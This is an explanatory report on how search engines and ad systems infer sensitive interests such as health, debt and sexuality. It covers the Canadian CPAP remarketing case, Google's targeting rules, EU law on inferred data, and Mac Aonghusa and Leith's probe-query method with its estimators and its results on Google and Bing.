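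A Canadian case shows that people can keep seeing health adverts after a search, and that it is hard to tell why. A man searched Google for a CPAP machine, which treats sleep apnoea by keeping the airway open during sleep. For up to a month afterwards, he saw adverts for these machines on unrelated websites, including one for comic strips. He complained to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which reported its findings in *Use of sensitive health information for targeting of Google ads* (2014).

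The regulator's staff reproduced the problem. They searched for CPAP machines, visited the top 20 to 40 sites in the results, and then went to nine unrelated sites that carried Google adverts. CPAP adverts appeared at once on many of them. The adverts kept appearing after the staff restarted their computers, and lasted for a week in the longest test. The staff confirmed from the pages' code that Google had placed the adverts, and ruled out coincidence because of their timing and number. A comparison with browsers that had never visited a CPAP site would have strengthened the argument.

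Google at first denied that the adverts drew on the man's past behaviour. It blamed a fault in its keyword advertising, which it said had shown adverts related to recent pages out of context. After the adverts continued, it accepted that remarketing was the cause. Remarketing lets an advertiser reach people who have already visited its website. The advertiser copies a piece of Google's code onto its pages, and when someone visits, the code sends Google a request to add that person's cookie to the advertiser's list. Google stores the list, and when the same cookie turns up on another site, the advertiser can bid to show an advert there.

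The man's query led him to a shop that put him on a remarketing list, so Google did not need to infer anything from the query itself. Google told the regulator that it had no interest categories related to health. Its policy already banned remarketing lists based on health information, but it relied on advertisers to apply that policy themselves. Google had also reviewed some users' complaints about this advertiser and let the campaign continue.

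The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that Google had broken Canadian law, which required express consent for such sensitive information. Google rejected the CPAP remarketing campaigns and promised staff training, more monitoring and better automated review. The regulator later said it was satisfied, although during the investigation its staff had kept finding sleep-apnoea adverts from other companies after Google stopped the first advertiser.

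### Google's current rules and their gaps

In *Ads that respect your privacy*, Google now promises users that it never bases the adverts it shows them on sensitive facts such as their health, race, religion or sexual orientation. Its detailed rules for advertisers are narrower and depend mostly on what the advert promotes.

Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising* bars a company promoting something in a "sensitive interest category" from using audiences it has built itself, because they may contain sensitive signals by accident. These audiences include people on its customer lists, past visitors to its site (the old remarketing lists) and people who resemble them. The company may still use audiences built by Google, such as people who seem about to buy a car or who have just moved house. Google says it excludes sensitive signals from these audiences.

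Google's *Health in personalized advertising* describes a health category that covers physical and mental conditions, disabilities, invasive procedures and treatments for chronic illness. Its examples now include CPAP machines. Google's *Update to the Personalized advertising policy (May 2025)* (2025) clarified that the category excludes content for healthcare professionals. The examples in Google's *Sexual orientation in personalized advertising* include gay dating, gay travel and information about bisexuality. Users under 18 should see no personalised adverts.

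Different rules may matter for the woman with the debts. In the United States and Canada, companies advertising consumer finance may not target people by age, gender, parental status, marital status or postcode. This protects her from exclusion on those grounds, but advertisers can still target her because she has searched for loans.

The largest gap in these rules is contextual advertising. A clinic can pay to appear beside searches for depression treatment without using a stored profile. The gap probably also covers adverts based on earlier searches in the same session. As the patio umbrella example showed, Google classes an advert that draws on a search from a few minutes ago as non-personalised. Read literally, a rule about personalised advertising doesn't stop a query about depression from influencing the adverts beside a vaguer query five minutes later. Google's promise never to use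 health information seems to rule this out, but Google does not say whether a recent query counts as health information.

Something similar happens on YouTube, which Google owns. In *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board’s Guidelines 3/2025*, Zard, Goga and colleagues report an experiment with user profiles that had opted out of personalisation. YouTube's explanations for the adverts mentioned only age and general location, but the researchers found that the profiles' search terms had triggered the adverts. They also describe how an advertiser can reach people with a sensitive trait by choosing what its advert appears beside. For instance, a seller of health supplements can pick videos titled "Coping with depression". The seller learns nothing about individual viewers beforehand, but it reaches much the same audience as it would with a list of depressed people.

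The rules also barely cover what Google infers internally. Google has to recognise sensitive signals before it can keep them out of an audience. Its help page *About privacy and personalized ads (formerly known as interest-based ads)* promises not to associate cookies with sensitive categories when showing personalised adverts, but this may not cover a vector, which can hold the same information without a label. An audience that Google considers harmless could also carry a sensitive signal. For example, an audience of people shopping for sugar-free food would presumably contain more diabetics than average.

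The last gap involves data that advertisers collect themselves. The ban on advertiser-built lists applies only to companies promoting sensitive products, so a college offering nursing degrees can use such lists. Google has other rules against misusing sensitive data, and *Personalized advertising*, its policy for website publishers, counts as sensitive any "sexual orientation inferred from a user's visit to a particular site". But when an advertiser uploads a list of customers for a neutral advert, Google may have no practical way to know why those people are on it. Google's reliance on advertisers' honesty was also central to the Canadian case, even though the advert there revealed the topic.

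### European law on inferred data

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Exceptions apply when, for example, the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly made public" the data.

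Debt can be sensitive for the person searching, but it is not one of the GDPR's special categories of data. Searches about debt are still personal data if the search engine can link them to a person, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply, but these searches don't get the extra protection that searches for cancer treatment would.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in August 2022 (case C-184/20) that Article 9 covers facts that could be inferred even if nobody has stated them, which matters for search engines because they can infer sensitive interests from queries and clicks. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required people in certain public roles to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including partners' names, from which most readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data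 that could indirectly disclose someone's orientation counts as processing special-category data.

In Case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, the Court applied this reasoning to online tracking. Germany's competition authority had challenged Meta for combining Facebook accounts with data about users' activity on other websites and apps. The Court held that linking a website visit, such as one to a gay dating site, with a user's account falls under Article 9 if it reveals information in a protected category, even if the information is wrong or the company did not want it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition covers the whole set. Visiting a website is also not enough to make a fact "manifestly public."

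In a third case, C-21/23, the Court held in October 2024 that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines count as health data even when the medicine is probably, but not certainly, for the buyer.

The reasoning in these cases seems to apply to search queries, although none of the cases concerned them. Thelma Arnold's search for "bipolar" could fall under Article 9 even though she was searching for a friend. The Court did not require the information to be correct, and a fact about the friend would count too. If a log mixes such queries with searches for landscapers, the whole log might need the stronger protection.

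It is hard to say where special-category data ends, because with enough data a company can infer something sensitive from almost anything. Part of the evidence in the pancreatic study was just the order of common complaints. On a narrow reading, ordinary queries become special-category data only when the company runs a classifier that draws the inference, which would leave most search logs under the ordinary rules until then. On a broad reading, the queries are already special-category data because someone could run such a classifier. This protects people against inferences they cannot foresee, but it risks making Article 9 so wide that companies ask for explicit consent to everything and users stop reading the requests. The Court's emphasis on what data could reveal favours the broad reading, though the Court has not had to decide how far that goes for a search engine.

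### The ban on profiled adverts

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further than the GDPR by prohibiting "providers of online platforms" from showing adverts based on profiling that uses special categories of data (Article 26(3), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers the ban absolute, applying even when users explicitly consent.

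As worded, this ban doesn't cover search engines. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, as YouTube does with videos. It defines search engines separately, and Article 26 doesn't mention them. The EDPB's draft guidelines (2025) also describe the ban as applying to providers of online platforms. The ban could therefore apply to YouTube but not to the results page of Google Search, even if Google used the same profile for both.

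The DSA's special regime for very large platforms also covers very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It requires both to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to privacy, which is a looser duty than a flat ban. Article 9 of the GDPR is still the firmer limit on search adverts, though explicit consent can lift its prohibition.

The DSA's ban applies only to adverts based on profiling, so it doesn't cover contextual adverts, wherever they appear. Zard and colleagues want regulators to widen the concept of profiling to include any attempt to estimate a person's link to a sensitive trait, even from the content beside an advert. This would close the loophole they found, but it might also cover a pharmacy's adverts for cough syrup beside searches for "cough". Much would depend on when regulators decided that an advert exploited a query rather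 than answered it.

### Changes under negotiation

The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament still had to settle its position before the final negotiations could begin. Earlier that month, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) had described the Parliament's political camps as far apart. In mid-November, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page still listed the GDPR changes as plans.

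One proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data so that data someone could use to identify a person would not always count. This could have affected search histories stored under a cookie instead of a name. EU member states rejected the change and kept the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

A Council of the EU document describes another proposal, the Commission's plan for an exception to Article 9 in the development and operation of AI. It would apply when a company doesn't aim to process sensitive data but some remains in the material anyway, and it would require safeguards. The member states' position also provides for the use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards. Such an exception could matter a great deal to a search company that trains a model on query logs. In the Meta case the Court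 held that a company's aims were irrelevant, but under the Commission's plan they would help decide whether the prohibition applies.

The privacy campaign group noyb objects most to a separate provision on the use of personal data "in the context of AI". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that it would let companies presume a legitimate interest in using almost any data they hold, including old chats, without asking for consent. The member states point to people's existing right to object, but noyb replies that this right would apply anyway and so adds no protection.

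## How does a probe query reveal what an engine has learned?

Mac Aonghusa and Leith send probe queries such as "help and advice" and compare the adverts on each result page with adverts from earlier sessions whose topics they know. If the new adverts look unlike those from ordinary sessions and similar to those from sessions about debt, they conclude that the engine has detected the topic.

### Learning as a ratio

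Outsiders can't see what probability an engine gives to a user's interest in debt, or whether it calculates one at all. Mac Aonghusa (2019), in *Personal privacy and online systems*, considers absolute measures of privacy problematic for such a system and measures privacy relative to a baseline instead. The baseline is what an observer knew before the session began, for example from the user's login profile and old queries. For a sensitive topic $c$ and step $k$ of the session, the measure is

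$$M_k(c) = \frac{\Pr(\text{interest in } c \mid \text{background and session up to step } k)}{\Pr(\text{interest in } c \mid \text{background alone})}$$

A session satisfies ε-indistinguishability for that topic if $M_k(c) \le e^{\varepsilon}$ at every step. This means that the probability of the interest never exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its starting value. An ε of 0 allows no rise at all, and an ε of 0.1 allows a rise of about a tenth, such as from 2% to 2.2%.

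In the earlier example of the woman in debt, three queries raised the probability from 2% to 83%, a ratio of more than 41. Only an ε above 3.7 would allow a ratio that large.

*Lowering the cost of anonymization* applies similar reasoning to the compressed records that companies use to count distinct people. An employee with access to these records might already suspect that their partner had seen a doctor. A small, bounded increase in that suspicion may be acceptable, but a large one is not.

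A ratio can be a misleading measure of harm. It can never exceed one divided by the starting probability, so if half of all users share an interest, the ratio cannot pass 2 even when the engine becomes certain. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% also gives a ratio of 2, though the engine has learned very little. ε-indistinguishability also measures only what a session adds, not how much the engine knows in total. If a long-term profile already put the woman's probability at 80%, the session could raise it by a factor of at most 1.25, and she would look well protected.

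The original definition limited only increases. *Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (Mac Aonghusa and Leith, 2017) added a lower limit of $e^{-\varepsilon}$, because evidence of lost interest in a topic can be as revealing as evidence of new interest. For instance, an engine that abruptly stops treating someone as an expectant parent may have learned something she would rather keep private.

### Choosing the probe

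To calculate the ratio directly, a tester would have to follow every query, page and click as the engine sees them. With a probe query, the tester has to examine only the probe pages. Mac Aonghusa and Leith suggest that a browser could send the probes automatically in the background.

A good probe is ambiguous. It could be about the sensitive topic or something else, so the engine has a choice of adverts. "Clear your debts" would fail because it would bring up debt adverts whatever the user had typed before. The probe should also fit the rest of the session. A search for football scores in the middle of a debt session might suggest that the user had changed topic, and insolvency firms would have little reason to bid on it.

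In their 2017 paper, Mac Aonghusa and Leith express the ideal as an equation:

$$\Pr(\text{interest in } c \mid \text{probe, background}) = \Pr(\text{interest in } c \mid \text{background})$$

This means the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the engine learns nothing new about the user from the probe. Real queries can only approximate this ratio, because people in trouble presumably type "help and advice" more often than people booking a holiday.

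The test script never clicks anything on a probe page, because a click would give the engine new evidence about the user's interests. If the script clicked an insolvency advert on the first probe page, the second might show more insolvency adverts because of that click alone, and the test would have caused the learning it was meant to detect.

Mac Aonghusa and Leith chose their probe words by running each of their scripts three times without probes and counting the terms on the result pages, after removing common words such as "the" and reducing the rest to their stems. Across Google and Bing, the most common term was "help", with a frequency score of 4.49, followed by "advice" (4.02), "symptom" (2.04) and "cause" (0.82). The next term, "person", scored 0.53. They combined the top four into two probes, "help and advice" for non-medical topics and "symptoms and causes" for medical ones.

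As a rough check on ambiguity, the researchers appended each probe to queries on a topic and noted how many results Google reported. A probe that left almost no results would have narrowed the search too much. For bankruptcy, adding "help and advice" kept 56% of the 86.9 million results, while adding "symptoms and causes" kept about 0.5%. For prostate cancer, the same probes kept 15% and 18%, respectively.

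Result counts are a crude guide to what an engine treats as plausible, and the check does not always support their choice. "Help and advice" kept more results for two of the three medical topics, anorexia and diabetes, which suggests that they chose "symptoms and causes" for those topics more by judgment than by the numbers. For payday loans, "symptoms and causes" kept 65% of results and "help and advice" only 9%, even though the first phrase makes little sense for a loan.

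The probe isn't entirely neutral for gambling addiction. The researchers built the queries in each script from a list of keywords, and the list for this topic includes both "help" and "advice", so the engine might treat the probe as another query about addiction. To test whether the probes could trigger detections by themselves, Mac Aonghusa and Leith inserted them into a script of random queries from Google Trends, a public list of popular searches. None of the 1,264 probes produced a sensitive detection. This suggests that the probes don't look sensitive on their own, but one could still add a little to the evidence in a session that is already about gambling.

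In the main scripts, a probe appeared after every one to five ordinary queries. The London script, for example, repeated the probe "help and advice" between searches for hotels and cheap show tickets.

### What the method has to assume

Deriving the ratio $M_k(c)$ from the adverts on a probe page requires several assumptions, which differ in how plausible they are and in what goes wrong if they are false.

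Mac Aonghusa and Leith assume that the response to a probe reflects whatever the engine has learned earlier in the session. This lets them ignore the earlier queries when they calculate a score. If the engine has inferred a debt problem but treats the probe "help and advice" as unrelated, the page won't change and the test will miss the inference.

They also assume that what an engine has learned will show in its adverts. Besides the commercial argument described earlier, they reason that users expect the ordinary results for a query to stay fairly stable, whereas an engine can change adverts freely. In their data, advert text did change much more than the text of the links. But some topics attract no advertisers, and an engine could use what it has learned in another part of the page, such as the news stories, and not in the adverts. In 2017 Mac Aonghusa and Leith accepted that their approach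 "can only observe what is shown". They thought this a minor limitation in practice, because probe pages carried two or three adverts on average and fewer than a tenth had none.

Adverts can also mislead by changing when the engine has learned nothing. For example, a general advice service may run out of budget at noon and an insolvency firm may take its place. Experiments that randomly assign users to groups can handle this better than comparisons with old adverts.

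To declare a session safe, a tester must also assume that nothing important happens between probes. Showing a violation doesn't require this assumption, because a ratio above the limit at any one probe violates ε-indistinguishability whatever happened at the other steps.

The last assumption is that individual words link adverts to topics. The method treats an advert as a collection of word stems and ignores their order and any pictures, so "get out of debt" and "get into debt" would look almost the same. It could still detect an advert that doesn't mention the topic, because each advert in the training data carries the label of the session in which it appeared. For example, Guha and colleagues found an advert for a nursing degree that a college aimed at gay men without mentioning them. If nursing adverts appeared only in sessions about homosexuality, rather than in all sessions, the word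 "nursing" would become evidence for that topic.

### Deriving the score

Let $a_k$ be the adverts on the probe page at step $k$, and leave the background knowledge out of the notation. If the probe response and its adverts reveal everything relevant, the ratio becomes

$$M_k(c) = \frac{\Pr(c \mid a_k)}{\Pr(c)}$$

The assumption about words makes the numerator tractable. Imagine picking one word at random from the page's adverts. The probability of topic $c$ is then an average over the words one might pick:

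$$\Pr(c \mid a_k) = \sum_w \Pr(c \mid w)\,\Pr(w \mid a_k)$$

It is hard to measure $\Pr(c \mid w)$, the probability of the topic given a word, but Bayes' rule turns it around:

$$\frac{\Pr(c \mid w)}{\Pr(c)} = \frac{\Pr(w \mid c)}{\Pr(w)}$$

Substituting this into the sum gives

$$M_k(c) = \sum_w \frac{\Pr(w \mid c)}{\Pr(w)}\,\Pr(w \mid a_k)$$

The fraction gives each word a weight. If "insolvency" is six times as common in adverts from debt sessions as in adverts overall, its weight for debt is 6. A word such as "free" has a weight of 1 if it is equally common in both. The ratio is the average weight of the words on the page.

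A tester can estimate each of these quantities by counting words in adverts. Mac Aonghusa and Leith call the result the PRI estimator. It gives the probability that an onlooker with the same collection of adverts would assign after seeing the page, and no longer includes the engine's own probability. This suits the case of a colleague glancing at the woman's screen. The estimator is evidence of what the engine has inferred only if the engine chooses adverts according to its inferences.

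### The prostate cancer example

The original paper estimates the weights from a set of training adverts $T$, of which $T(c)$ came from sessions on topic $c$. It writes $\phi(w \mid a)$ for the share of advert $a$'s words that are $w$, and gives the estimator as

$$\hat{M}_k(c) = \sum_w \left( \frac{\sum_{a \in T(c)} \phi(w \mid a)}{\sum_{a \in T} \phi(w \mid a)} \cdot \sum_{a \in a_k} \phi(w \mid a) \right)$$

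Mac Aonghusa and Leith illustrate this with a tiny training set that has two labels, "prostate" and "other". They then score a real advert that Google showed on a probe page during a session about prostate cancer. Reduced to word stems, the advert reads "patient choos safer treat here", which doesn't name a disease.

Three of the advert's five words never occur in the training adverts, so they contribute nothing. The other two, "treat" and "here", each make up a fifth of the advert.

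| Word | Total share, prostate adverts | Total share, other adverts | Weight for prostate | Weight for other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| treat | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| here | 1/6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The score for prostate is $0.2 \times (0.6 + 1.0) = 0.32$, and the score for other is $0.2 \times (0.4 + 0) = 0.08$, so the advert points to prostate cancer four times as strongly as to anything else.

More than half of the prostate score comes from the word "here", which has nothing to do with medicine and counts only because it happened to appear in a prostate advert in the training set. With so few adverts, such accidents are inevitable. The real training set for Google came from more than 1,300 queries, which makes these accidents less likely but still possible, especially for topics with few advertisers.

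### Correcting and smoothing the formula

Something is wrong with these scores. $M_k(c)$ is supposed to be the probability after the session divided by the probability before it, so a score of 0.32 would mean the session made an interest in prostate cancer less likely. The score for "other" is also below 1. The two probabilities can't both fall, because the user in this example must be interested in one or the other.

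In a footnote to their 2017 paper, Mac Aonghusa and Leith acknowledge that the formula they had printed was incorrect. The new version joins all the adverts for a topic into one long text before counting, and compares how common a word is in each text:

$$\hat{M}_k(c) = \sum_w \frac{\phi(w \mid T(c))}{\phi(w \mid T)} \cdot \phi(w \mid a_k)$$

It also ignores unknown words when calculating shares, so "treat" and "here" now each make up half of the prostate advert. The published figures imply that the training set had ten words of prostate adverts and ten of other adverts. "Treat" occurs once in each group, so its weight is 1 for both topics. "Here" makes up a tenth of the prostate text and a twentieth of the whole training set, so its weight is 2 for prostate and 0 for other. The corrected scores are therefore 1.5 for prostate and 0.5 for other.

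If the two topics were equally likely at the start, these scores mean that the advert raises the probability of an interest in prostate cancer from 50% to 75% and lowers that of the other topic from 50% to 25%. *It wasn't me! Plausible Deniability in Web Search*, an earlier version of the 2017 work, includes a proof that the true ratios average 1 across topics when all topics start equally likely. A score is therefore evidence for a topic if it is well above 1 and against it if it is well below.

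The mistake matters less for detection than for measuring ε. The original test compares each score with scores from the training data, so a formula on the wrong scale can still separate debt sessions from ordinary ones. But you can't tell from a score of 0.32 how far the session has moved the probability.

The 2017 paper also introduces PRI+, a smoothed version. It adds a small number λ to every word count $n$:

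$$\phi_\lambda(w \mid W) = \frac{\lambda + n(w \mid W)}{\sum_v \left(\lambda + n(v \mid W)\right)}$$

Here $W$ is any text and $v$ runs over the words in the dictionary. PRI+ uses these smoothed shares in place of $\phi$ throughout the corrected formula. Mac Aonghusa and Leith set λ to 0.001 after trying values on the training data, so a word that never appeared in the debt adverts is counted as appearing 0.001 times. This prevents a chance gap in the training data from reducing a word's weight to zero. Because λ is so small, smoothing usually changes the scores only slightly, and in the prostate example they are still 1.50 and 0.50 to two decimal places. Smoothing also keeps every score above zero, which their later estimator, PDE, requires because it divides one score by another.

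PRI+ also changes the score for pages with no recognisable advert text. Plain PRI would give every topic a score of zero on such a page, as if it were strong evidence against all of them. The researchers wanted a score of 1, meaning no evidence either way, but the printed rule doesn't quite achieve this. It sets each word's share to 1, so the weighted shares add up, on average, to the size of the whole dictionary. Setting the entire score to 1 would give the intended result.

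### When a score counts as detection

The original test sets its score thresholds from training sessions instead of using $e^{\varepsilon}$. For each topic, Mac Aonghusa and Leith calculate the mean and standard deviation (a measure of how widely values vary) of the scores from training sessions on that topic, then set a band extending three standard deviations either side of the mean. A session fails the test for privacy when its scores fall in the wrong bands, regardless of the corresponding value of ε.

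The bands are used to test whether the engine has learned any sensitive topic and, if so, which one. A score for "other", the category for ordinary searches, that falls outside the "other" band is grounds to reject the hypothesis that the engine has learned nothing sensitive. To name a particular topic, the page's score for that topic must also fall inside the topic's own band.

The following figures are invented. They show a probe page from a session on bankruptcy, scored for three topics.

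| Topic | Mean in training | Standard deviation | Band | Score on this page | Inside the band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 to 2.00 | 0.3 | No |
| Bankruptcy | 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.90 to 2.70 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Payday loans | 1.7 | 0.25 | 0.95 to 2.45 | 1.2 | Yes |

The score for "other" is far below its band, so the page doesn't look like one from an ordinary session. If scores in ordinary sessions follow a bell curve, about 0.3% of them will fall outside the band by chance. Mac Aonghusa and Leith flag a session if any of its five probes falls outside its band, which would wrongly flag around 1.3% of ordinary sessions if the probes were independent. This is close to the 1% they measured. If the scores don't follow a bell curve, false flags could be more common, since as many as one score in nine can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.

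Even here, the calculation tests whether the adverts look like those in earlier ordinary sessions, and they might differ for reasons other than learning. Because the rule is two-sided, a page that looks *more* ordinary than usual, with an "other" score of 2.3, would also count as evidence of sensitive learning.

Naming the topic is more questionable. The bankruptcy score lies inside the bankruptcy band. In such a case, Mac Aonghusa and Leith "cannot reject the hypothesis that learning of topic c has occurred", and they count the page as a detection. But failing to reject a hypothesis only means that the evidence doesn't contradict it. The page in the table is also consistent with payday loans, so the same rule detects both topics.

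The rule also makes the method report a topic more readily when it is worse at recognising that topic's adverts. If the training scores for bankruptcy varied twice as much, the band would be twice as wide and more pages would fall inside it. The requirement that the page must fall outside the "other" band limits the damage, because a wide band can't by itself turn an ordinary page into a sensitive one. A wide band can still lead the method to assign the wrong sensitive topic, which matters to a user who would not mind a colleague knowing about her payday loan but would mind a great deal about bankruptcy.

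Mac Aonghusa and Leith chose three standard deviations after checking the rule on their training data. They say that narrower bands produce more false negatives and wider ones more false positives, which is true of the band for a sensitive topic. The reverse is true of the "other" band, because a narrower band is easier to leave. Since both bands use the same width, changing it makes one part of the test stricter and the other more lenient.

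*It wasn't me!* replaces the bands with a direct comparison. Its authors treat the scores for all the topics on a page as a single point, and work out the average point for training pages on each topic. A new page goes to whichever topic has the nearest average, after scaling for how much the scores vary:

$$Z_i = \sum_j \left( \frac{P_j - \mu_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}} \right)^2$$

Here $P_j$ is the page's score for topic $j$, and $\mu_{ij}$ and $\sigma_{ij}$ are the mean and spread of that score on training pages about topic $i$. The rule assigns the page to the topic with the smallest $Z_i$, or to "other" if there is a tie, so two topics can no longer both pass. However, it chooses the smallest $Z_i$ even when the page is far from every average, so it doesn't guarantee that a set of adverts for garden furniture will be assigned to "other".

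### Adverts change, so the test goes out of date

These weights and bands describe the adverts that were running when the tester collected the training data. Mac Aonghusa and Leith compared data gathered six months apart and found that up to 30% of the terms in adverts could change. New firms start to bid, and existing ones rewrite their slogans.

The original paper's formula could produce false alarms when adverts contain new words. It counts unknown words towards an advert's length, which lowers every score. In the prostate example, three of the five words were unknown, so the two scores added up to only 0.4. If adverts in ordinary sessions gradually gained new words, the "other" score would eventually fall below its band, and the engine would seem to be learning sensitive topics when only the vocabulary had changed. The corrected formula avoids this by ignoring unknown words, but each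 remaining word then has more influence on the score.

In their 2017 experiments, Mac Aonghusa and Leith used the same training set of about 1,000 queries so that they could compare results, and did not retrain as new adverts appeared. They note that a tool for everyday use could add new words as it encountered them. But someone has to supply the topic for each new advert, either by labelling it by hand or by running fresh sessions on every sensitive topic. A user who ran those sessions from her own browser would have to search regularly for bankruptcy, cancer and gambling, which would give the engine the evidence she wanted to keep from it.

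## What did the probe-query experiments on Google and Bing find?

Mac Aonghusa and Leith tested Google and Bing with probe queries over 28 days in November and December 2014. In nearly every session about a sensitive topic, at least one of five probe pages carried adverts that they could distinguish from those of an ordinary session using their PRI estimator. Detection from a single page was much less reliable. A separate result about clicks may reflect the number of adverts on a page more than what the engine had learned.

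### How the trial worked

The researchers treated eleven topics as sensitive. Ten were medical, financial or personal: anorexia, diabetes, prostate cancer, disability, bankruptcy, payday loans, unemployment, divorce, gambling addiction and homosexuality. The eleventh was London, an interest few people would hide but a search engine might well have reason to track. The control topic, "other", used the 50 most popular queries on Google Trends, leaving out any that contained words from the sensitive topics.

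Each topic had a script of 25 to 40 queries, including the probes. The researchers drew words at random from a list of keywords and turned them by hand into queries a person might type. For example, "fat" became "why am i so fat". A program ran the scripts every morning and evening in an automated desktop browser, pausing for up to ten seconds between queries. If the topic's keywords made up more than a tenth of the visible text, the program clicked the link or advert, stayed on the page for five seconds and went back.

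The program ran every script for three registered users and one anonymous user. Between runs it logged out, deleted cookies, history and cache, and waited at least twenty minutes, so that a session on diabetes would not affect a later session on divorce. The trial therefore studied context within a session and cannot show how long an engine retains a topic when a user keeps her cookies.

The 28-day campaign included 37,134 queries, of which 9,101 were probes. About 9% of the data was used to train the estimator and the rest to test it. Because both parts came from the same campaign, the test adverts were much like the training adverts. The estimator would probably do worse for a real user with her own wording and a training set some months old.

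### How much the pages changed

The text of Google's adverts changed by 17% to 40% on average from one probe to the next, depending on the topic, while the text of its links changed by less than 3%. On Bing, adverts changed by 12% to 65% and links by 5% or less. Mac Aonghusa and Leith took this as strong support for their assumption that learning shows mainly in the adverts.

It supports only part of that assumption. Adverts vary enough to reveal learning, but they also vary without it. In control sessions, which had no theme to learn, Google's adverts changed by about 28%, more than in the sessions on disability, divorce, unemployment or London. The amount of change is therefore poor evidence of learning, so the test depends on what the new adverts contain.

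Bing's adverts changed most for the three medical topics, at 49% to 65%, compared with 12% to 17% for the other sensitive topics. The medical scripts used a different probe, so the probe's wording may explain this difference just as well as the topic does.

### Detection by session and by topic

The main test treated the first five probes in a run as a session and flagged the session if at least one probe page was suspicious. It flagged 100% of sensitive-topic sessions on Google and 91% on Bing, along with 1% of control sessions on each engine.

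The 1% false-alarm rate probably reflects about one session. Google's test data contained 4,488 probes, enough for at most 897 sessions of five probes each, or about 75 sessions per topic if they were evenly spread. One false alarm in 75 sessions is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

The separate control run produced no sensitive detections in 1,264 probes, which is better evidence against false alarms. It also suggests that "symptoms and causes" doesn't make a page look medical by itself, although Mac Aonghusa and Leith don't report results for the two phrases separately.

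The next table gives the results by topic. "Detected" is the share of sessions on a topic in which the test found that topic, and "false" is how often it found the topic in sessions about something else. The last column is from the click experiment, described below.

| Topic | Advert change, Google / Bing | Detected, Google / Bing | False, Google / Bing | Score rise with clicks, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
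| Anorexia | 35% / 65% | 100% / 100% | 4% / 0% | 49% |
| Bankruptcy | 39% / 16% | 100% / 98% | 4% / 9% | 30% |
| Diabetes | 40% / 49% | 96% / 100% | 8% / 7% | 417% |
| Disability | 17% / 12% | 100% / 99% | 0% / 7% | 57% |
| Divorce | 22% / 16% | 100% / 99% | 0% / 2% | 153% |
| Gambling addiction | 34% / 16% | 100% / 99% | 0% / 5% | 108% |
| Homosexuality | 34% / 14% | 98–100% | 0% / 0% | 158% |
| London | 25% / 16% | 99% / 99% | 0% / 13% | 63% |
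| Payday loans | 30% / 17% | 99% / 99% | 0% / 8% | 62% |
| Prostate cancer | 35% / 53% | 99% / 99% | 0% / 4% | 451% |
| Unemployment | 23% / 14% | 100% / 99% | 0% / 3% | 62% |
| Control | 28% / 18% | – | – | 233% |

The Bing figures are hard to reconcile. The test can name a topic only after finding that the page falls outside the band for ordinary sessions, so it should never name topics more often than it flags sessions. But it named the right topic in at least 98% of sessions and flagged only 91%. The topic results may have used whole runs, which would give each session more than five chances, but the paper doesn't specify this. The 91% is the safer figure to quote.

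Bing also provided the estimator with fewer different adverts per probe, 1.7 compared with 3.3 on Google. Its adverts for disability, divorce, gambling, homosexuality and unemployment overlapped a good deal. On both engines, bankruptcy and payday loans attracted similar adverts, as did the medical topics to a lesser extent. An onlooker might therefore learn that the woman with the debts has money trouble, but not which kind.

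These results came from the PRI formula that the researchers later corrected. In 2017 Mac Aonghusa and Leith ran the smoothed version, PRI+, on data from the 2014 trial and reported 100% detection with no false detections. So the finding doesn't depend on the faulty formula. But a second analysis of the same pages can't show whether another month would have given the same result.

### From one page to five

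On Google, the test recognised a sensitive topic on only 62% of individual probe pages, with a false positive rate of 1%. When the researchers left out the first probe of each session, recognition rose to 66% and stayed there. Detection by session can still be 100% because the test needs to succeed on only one of a session's five probes.

If each probe has a probability $r$ of revealing the topic, and the probes are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ probes reveals it is

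$$P(\text{session detected}) = 1 - (1-r)^n$$

With $r = 0.62$ and $n = 5$, the probability of missing all five times is $0.38^5$, or about 0.008, so the test should detect 99.2% of sessions. With $r = 0.66$ it should detect 99.5%. The probability of at least one false alarm grows with $n$ in the same way.

| Probes in the session | Topic detected at least once | At least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
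| 1 | 62.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 85.6% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 97.9% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 4.9% |

The assumption that the five results are independent is probably false. All five pages come from the same browser within a few minutes, and an advertiser that wins the first auction may well win the next. If the five results always agreed, the test would detect only 62% of sessions. The measured rate was 100%, so the results did not always agree, but some dependence is still likely. In the 2017 Google data, the median and maximum scores for anorexia were the same at all five probes, which suggests that the adverts barely changed during a session.

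The false alarms don't fit the assumption that probes are independent very well either. If they were independent, a false alarm rate of 1% per probe would produce a rate of nearly 5% per session, but the trial found 1%. Rounding could explain the gap, as could false alarms clustering in the same few sessions.

By the same formula, a session rate can be high even when the signal on each page is weak. If probes are independent, Bing's 91% over five probes requires a success rate of only about 38% per probe. The difference between Google and Bing is therefore fairly small per session but much larger per page.

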